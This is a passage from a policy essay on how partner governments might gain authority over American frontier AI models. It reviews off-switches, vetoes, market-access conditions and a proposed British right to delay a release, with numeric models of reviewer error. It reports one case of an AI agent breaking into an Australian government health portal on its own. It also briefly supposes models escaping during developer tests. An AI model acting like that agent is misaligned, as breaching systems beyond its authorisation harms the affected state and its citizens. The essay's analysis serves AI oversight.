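The United States retains considerable leverage over such a site. It can refuse licences for replacement chips, and the companies that operate the site are subject to American law. A host that seized the site would therefore gain ageing hardware and perhaps an encrypted model. As with the locks on nuclear weapons, how long the owner kept control would depend on how quickly the host's engineers could get round the encryption.

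### The breach in Australia

In late September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the incident as one of the first known cases of an AI agent breaking into a public agency on its own.

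Australia was neither the developer's home state nor the customer the agent was working for. It had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents or how securely it contained them. Australian law could offer remedies afterwards, such as a criminal investigation or a claim for damages, but these could not have kept the agent away from the portal. The government could have protected itself only by securing the portal better, without knowing what the agent could do.

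The incident also shows why the duty to report matters more to a state like Australia than to the United States. The US government has testing agreements with OpenAI and can summon its executives. A foreign government has to detect an intrusion itself or wait until the company or the US government chooses to tell it. About two weeks after Albanese's disclosure, the American task force demanded that developers report incidents, but a report to the US government would help Australia only if the US government passed it on.

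The reasoning about Iceland's banks implies that a company that bears little of the harm from an intrusion abroad has too little reason to prevent it. When OpenAI's agents break into a friendly government's computers, its reputation suffers and regulators take notice, but only if the victim finds out. A company that expected only one intrusion in four to be discovered would count a harm of 100 units to its reputation as 25.

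Besides the Australian case, The Jakarta Post reports that attackers using AI had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. In Britain, millions of people could not use many online benefit services for days, and the government had not said who was responsible. These cases differ from the Australian one because people directed the attacks, and because halting a single company's model might not have prevented them. The attackers may have used a downloaded model that no developer can switch off.

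### Washington, Beijing and the human in command

The United States and China have the most authority over frontier developers. At a September summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. It also cites a researcher, Christopher LaRoche, who warned that if one country's AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it would be unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

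The channel gives neither government authority over the other's models. An American official could use it to tell Beijing that a runaway agent was an accident, but Beijing could not make the American company switch the agent off. China has strong control over its developers, but that control is spread across agencies. Lee and Hedlin write that China has no central body for AI safety, although officials from two agencies have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

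Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The American broadcaster VOA notes that the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks. Chinese state media reported a broader remark by Xi, that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent's account is evidence of a shared attitude but a weak basis for predicting what either army would do.

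Even a written version of Bessent's formula would not settle which country's human decides, which is the question that matters to an ally. An American officer who approved a strike recommended by an AI system would satisfy the formula even if the country hosting the base had not agreed. To protect itself, the host would need an older kind of arrangement, such as the one Truman and Churchill announced in 1952, which made American use of British bases a matter for joint decision.

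AI could also weaken a consent right that an ally still holds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure might rely on a machine's recommendations. Suppose an AI system interprets radar data for a joint air-defence command and recommends raising the alert. Canada's prime minister could keep the formal right to decide for Canadian forces, as Diefenbaker did in 1962. But if he had only five minutes to decide and could not question how the system reached its finding, he would be approving the judgement of whoever built and tested it.

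The incident channel has a similar weakness. If an AI agent from an American company got into a Chinese power grid, the official in Washington would first have to learn what had happened from the company. Until developers have a clear duty to report such incidents by a deadline, Beijing might well detect the intrusion before Washington could explain it.

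## Proposals to give partner governments authority over frontier AI

At the end of 2026, no foreign government could make an American developer delay a model's release in the United States. Several published proposals would change this, and others would let countries rely less on American models. The proposals differ on who would have the power to start, stop and inspect.

| Proposal | Who could start a large model | Who could stop it | Who would inspect | Who could take the power back |
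|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulators with international certificates | A developer with its home state's approval | The home state | The home state, with an international agency checking its work | The home state, at the risk of losing its certificate |
| American–Chinese agreement | Nobody above a size limit; below it, a developer with both powers' approval | Either power before training, a technical body afterwards | Both powers | Either power, by vetoing the body's decisions |
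| Joint project of other states | Leaders whom the members appoint | Not settled | Not settled | The members |
| Collective off-switches | An international body | The body, or about 30 percent of its members | The body and its members | Enough members acting together |
| Conditions on market access | The developer | Each importing state, in its own market | Testers and auditors the importing state accepts | The importing state |

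### Certified regulators and an allied project

The proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) begins with each state regulating the developers on its own territory. Companies would at first notify their government of large training runs and might later need its approval, as they do for rocket launches. An international agency would monitor the national regimes, and only states with certified regimes could import the most advanced chips. Some of the checking could be automatic. An auditor would send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about the work.

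In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would certify states instead of companies, and certified states would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified states.

Both designs leave the authority to order a stop with the home state. Partners would judge whether the American regulator was good enough, not whether a particular model was safe. The FAA would surely have passed such an audit in 2017, the year it certified the 737 MAX. The chip penalty is also weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

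Partner governments do have some leverage through the supply of AI chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies each, and some of the most important companies are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. But chips already in American data centres would keep working, so an export ban would take months or years to have much effect, which is too slow to stop a dangerous release.

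Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the largest models together in secure facilities. Allied engineers inside the project would see much more than outside testers do. However, the United States, as the leader, could probably leave and continue alone, while its allies could not, so an allied vote against a training run might have little effect. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also objects to closed groups of this kind because the risks extend beyond their members' borders.

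### A veto each for Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want to stop everyone from building AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks until somebody knows how to do it safely. Their draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve in writing before training starts.

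A technical body could pause a training run already under way. An executive council above it would at first include only the United States and China, and each country could veto the technical body's decisions.

The veto works well before training, because one worried government is enough to prevent a dangerous run. Once a run has begun, however, the government whose company is training the model could, on a plain reading, veto an order to pause it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. A better rule would keep a pause in place until both powers agreed to lift it.

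Each country would keep its own chips but would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach in a week the level of ability that now takes it two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which inspectors would have to enforce largely through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

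MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that enemies have often joined forces against a greater threat, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Germany. This responds to the objection that a rival government seems an unlikely candidate for a veto because its bias could be enormous. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear than an invading army and isn't external in the same way. The analogy also depends on both governments fearing AI to a similar degree. If only one fears it, that government will want to block nearly everything, and the other will try to leave the arrangement.

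America's allies would gain little. The council could invite other members to its discussions, but they could not vote unless it admitted them. Britain, for example, would have to obey limits it could not change.

### Building a rival model, or holding the off-switch

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together. Member states would oversee the project, and appointed leaders would run it with enough freedom to act quickly. Members would have full authority, but only over the models they build together.

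A frontier AI project run by partner governments would start far behind the United States. In October 2025, the other G7 countries had AI computing equal to about 79,000 H100s, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, though they warn that these figures are unreliable. They expect the project to spend less by choosing promising methods, and they note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The project would still need American chips, so the United States would keep considerable physical control over it.

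A new frontier developer would also worsen the unilateralist's curse, because one more organisation could release something dangerous. The project might contribute more to oversight through its staff, since people who have trained a large model can better judge whether an American company's safety tests are adequate.

A "multi-sovereign" scheme would instead concentrate most frontier computing in a few remote sites under an international body, and give member states remote off-switches. About 30 percent of the members could together shut a project down. If there were ten members, each as reliable as the overseers in the aviation example and making independent errors, requiring three votes would stop all but about 0.2 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly stop about 7 percent of safe ones.

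Those figures are too optimistic, because the ten members would rely heavily on the same monitoring system. Anyone who hacked the switches could also turn off much of the world's AI at once. As a last resort, a state could attack the sites with missiles, but a mistaken halt is no longer the less harmful error if it might start a war. Above all, the United States would have to give up physical control of its most valuable computers before it knew whether the scheme worked.

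### Routes that need no American grant

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, should use their combined market as leverage by admitting only models that have passed pre-deployment tests and an independent audit. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on a safety agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

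The wording of the condition matters a great deal. Suppose these countries provide 25 of the 100 units of revenue a developer earns in a year, and testing takes 30 days. If the developer releases its model in America immediately and waits only in these countries, it loses at most a twelfth of 25 units, or about 2. It would probably do so, and an untested model that could attack computers anywhere would be on sale in America. Now suppose the countries refuse, for a year, any model that its developer has released anywhere before they have tested it. The developer would rather wait everywhere, and lose at most a twelfth of 100 units, or about 8, than release early and lose 25.

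A country that provided only 5 units of revenue couldn't do this alone. Even the larger group would have to go without the best models for a year if a developer refused its demands, and Washington might retaliate. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks it is unrealistic for such countries to seek leverage and would have their safety advocates work on how their own societies use AI. That is sound advice for most countries acting alone, but less so for a group that can stay united.

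The British prime minister plans to seek an AI compact in the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Because the group includes both the United States and China, an agreement there could cover nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 cannot bind its members. A compact would change what developers must do only if governments then passed laws or made market access depend on compliance, and the United States could decline to do either.

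Smaller states may also gain influence by becoming good at verifying claims about AI systems. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that because these systems are opaque, governments rely on certification and audits, which shifts authority to whoever conducts them. When great powers cannot verify each other's claims, a technically capable third country can act as a broker. AISI could fill this role if developers give it access to their models.

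### A British right to delay a release for 30 days

A narrower grant would build on the testing AISI already does. Washington could adopt a rule like this one:

A developer gives AISI and the American reviewer the same version of a new model on the same day. If AISI finds within two weeks that the model can break into a defended company network without human help, Britain may postpone the release once, for 30 days. The president may end the delay early by publishing the reasons.

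After the June order took two models offline for 18 days, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called for a response between those two extremes. One option is a month's delay, during which defenders could repair their systems.

Britain's bias depends on who bears the harm and who pays for the delay. Suppose that for a dangerous model a month's delay prevents 40 units of harm worldwide, and that delaying any model costs 4 units in lost sales and benefits. For the world as a whole, a delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 4/40, or 10 percent. With invented shares of the harm and the cost, each party would choose a different threshold:

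| Whose interests count | Share of the harm | Share of the cost of delay | Delay worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| United States | 50% | 80% | 16% |
| The developer | 5% | 60% | Never |

Britain is over-cautious by American standards. When needless protection does little harm, this is safer than being too lax. But if Washington threatened a tariff that would cost Britain 0.6 units whenever it used the right, Britain's threshold for using it would rise to 20 percent, making Britain laxer than the United States.

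The trigger in this rule is a test that American officials could repeat. Critics of government discretion want this sort of trigger. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary on American legislation, proposes a clear-cut threshold and a hearing before a judge as safeguards. It cites a draft by Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anyone can apply that definition after a disaster, but applying it before a release requires predicting the damage. The rule's test avoids that prediction by measuring what the model can do, but it covers only one danger. A model that fails at hacking might still help someone make a biological weapon.

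The rule would also require Washington to change its own procedure. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the June 2026 executive order provides for the American government to preview models that meet a classified threshold before any "trusted partner" sees them. Unless Washington disclosed the threshold, Britain might not know that a model existed until the preview was over.

Britain would have no physical control over a release. The model would stay on the developer's servers, and Britain would have nothing like the RAF officer's key, so an American law or order would have to forbid the developer from releasing it. This makes the grant of authority weak for Britain but safe for the United States, since the president could end a mistaken delay within a day, and the delay would lapse even if he did nothing.

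The right would also come too late for some dangers, because it would apply only to a release. A developer could keep using the model internally during the delay, and a model that escaped during the developer's own tests might do damage before anyone planned to sell it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain development as well as deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, the right could take effect before training, when halting does more to prevent harm inside the company.

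### What the United States would gain

The United States would already have its own reviewer, so Britain's right is useful to it only if AISI catches something that reviewer misses. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous and each reviewer has the same error rates as the overseers in the aviation example. For the United States, the net loss from missing a dangerous model is 16.8 units, which is 20 units (half of the 40 units of preventable harm) minus the 3.2 units it would have lost to a delay. A needless delay loses it 3.2 units.

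With only its own reviewer, the United States loses an average of 0.79 units per model compared with perfect judgement. If Britain can order a delay too, the loss falls to 0.70. Together, the two countries catch more of the dangerous models, but they also delay more models needlessly, which offsets most of the gain.

Shared evidence further reduces the benefit of adding Britain's AISI as a second reviewer. If there is a 20 percent chance that both reviewers rely on the same flawed information from the developer, the loss is 1.03 with the American reviewer alone and 1.00 with AISI added. If AISI designs its own tests and so avoids the flaw, the loss falls to 0.77. The United States should therefore care more about whether AISI works independently than about whether it has a formal right.

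The United States might get the same benefit by voluntarily heeding AISI's warnings. When exactly one of two independent reviewers objects, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 21 percent, which is above the American threshold of 16 percent. An American reviewer who trusted AISI would therefore delay the model on AISI's warning even if not required to. The formal right makes a difference when American officials would ignore a good warning, for instance because the developer has influence in the White House.

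### The same right in four hands

Washington could instead share the right among the American reviewer, Britain, a second host state such as Japan, and an auditor hired by the developer. The next table gives the expected loss per model, this time counting harm and costs worldwide. With these numbers, the loss is 3.6 times the sum of the share of dangerous models missed and the share of safe models delayed.

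| Who can order a delay | Independent errors | 20% chance of shared bad data | Auditor and American reviewer never object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Britain alone | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Any one of the four | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Any two of the four | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Requiring two objections works best when all four reviewers do their jobs, even if they sometimes share bad data. It fails when the auditor fears losing its client and the White House tells the American reviewer to approve everything. Britain and Japan must then both object for the group to act, and the group misses about half of the dangerous models, which is worse than Britain would do alone.

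Letting any one of the four governments order a delay protects against that kind of capture, but together they would delay about a third of safe models. When all four rely on the same bad data, this rule does no better than letting Britain decide alone.

The four governments could also use their 30-day delays one after another, holding a model for 120 days in total. All delays should therefore run within the same 30-day period. A compromise would let any one government hold a model for ten days but require a second government to object before the hold could continue for the remaining twenty. This is similar to the two-week limit on halts by a single overseer.

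Japan might copy the report from Britain's AISI, since few experts can test a frontier model. Its vote would then add no new evidence, although it would make it harder for Washington to punish the delay. The rule should require each party to run at least one test of its own, so that there are four independent checks.

### American objections and the partners' replies

One American objection is that foreign testers might leak information. Scher and colleagues admit that the inspections they propose could reveal secrets, and their draft would have inspectors examine code and data under supervision and take no data away. Britain could accept similar limits, or test a model through a secure connection without holding its weights.

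Partners can also reply that the companies are an easier target. Belfield noted in 2024 that no developer's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights of American models. If so, withholding a model from AISI does little to protect it. But this reply works only if AISI's security is good, so Britain should let American experts test it.

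The risk of losing the lead over China is a stronger objection to a long halt than to a month's delay. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A 30-day delay to a release doesn't pause research, because the developer can keep improving the model and start on the next one. The developer does lose revenue and the chance to see how customers use the model during the delay. Frequent delays would set developers back more, which is a reason to allow only one per model.

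The hardest objection to answer concerns accountability. American voters can't remove a British minister whose decision costs an American company a month of sales, and the company might not be able to appeal to an American court. The Cato commentary already calls the president's discretion over models too wide, and a foreign government's would be even harder to check.

Partners reply that the present arrangement isn't accountable to the people it affects either. Britons had no vote on the June order that cut them off from two models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes other countries' economies and politics to decisions made elsewhere. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar point about American offers of "sovereign AI", under which partners choose the rules for using a system while the United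 States keeps control of the underlying chips, models and cloud services.

Americans have cause for complaint about the existing controls too. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models last summer through informal negotiations. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by the president less transparent and less accountable than laws or ordinary rules. A British delay with a published test and a fixed end would be easier to scrutinise than the June order was. Because the president could cancel the delay, an elected American would still be responsible for the outcome. That answers much of the objection, but it also weakens the British right.

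A Hoover Institution report by Philip Zelikow and colleagues in late 2024 urged the US government to design its AI defences for a coalition and not only for America's own security, while accepting that each country's leaders would put their own country first. US policy since then has been less generous to allies. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the executive order for the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, set detailed rules for American companies using government supercomputers but included only one sentence about possible collaboration with security partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that several European governments had just joined an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains while the White House was restricting their access to the best models. Their cooperation on supply chains gives these governments some bargaining power, but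 they did not get a say over the models in return for joining.

A president could use an executive order to grant Britain a right to delay, but the same president or the next one could cancel it. A law would be more durable. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, though this doesn't show that Americans would accept giving a foreign government the power to delay. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so they would need many Republican votes. Until Trump leaves office in January 2029, a British right to delay would probably last only as long as he wanted it to.
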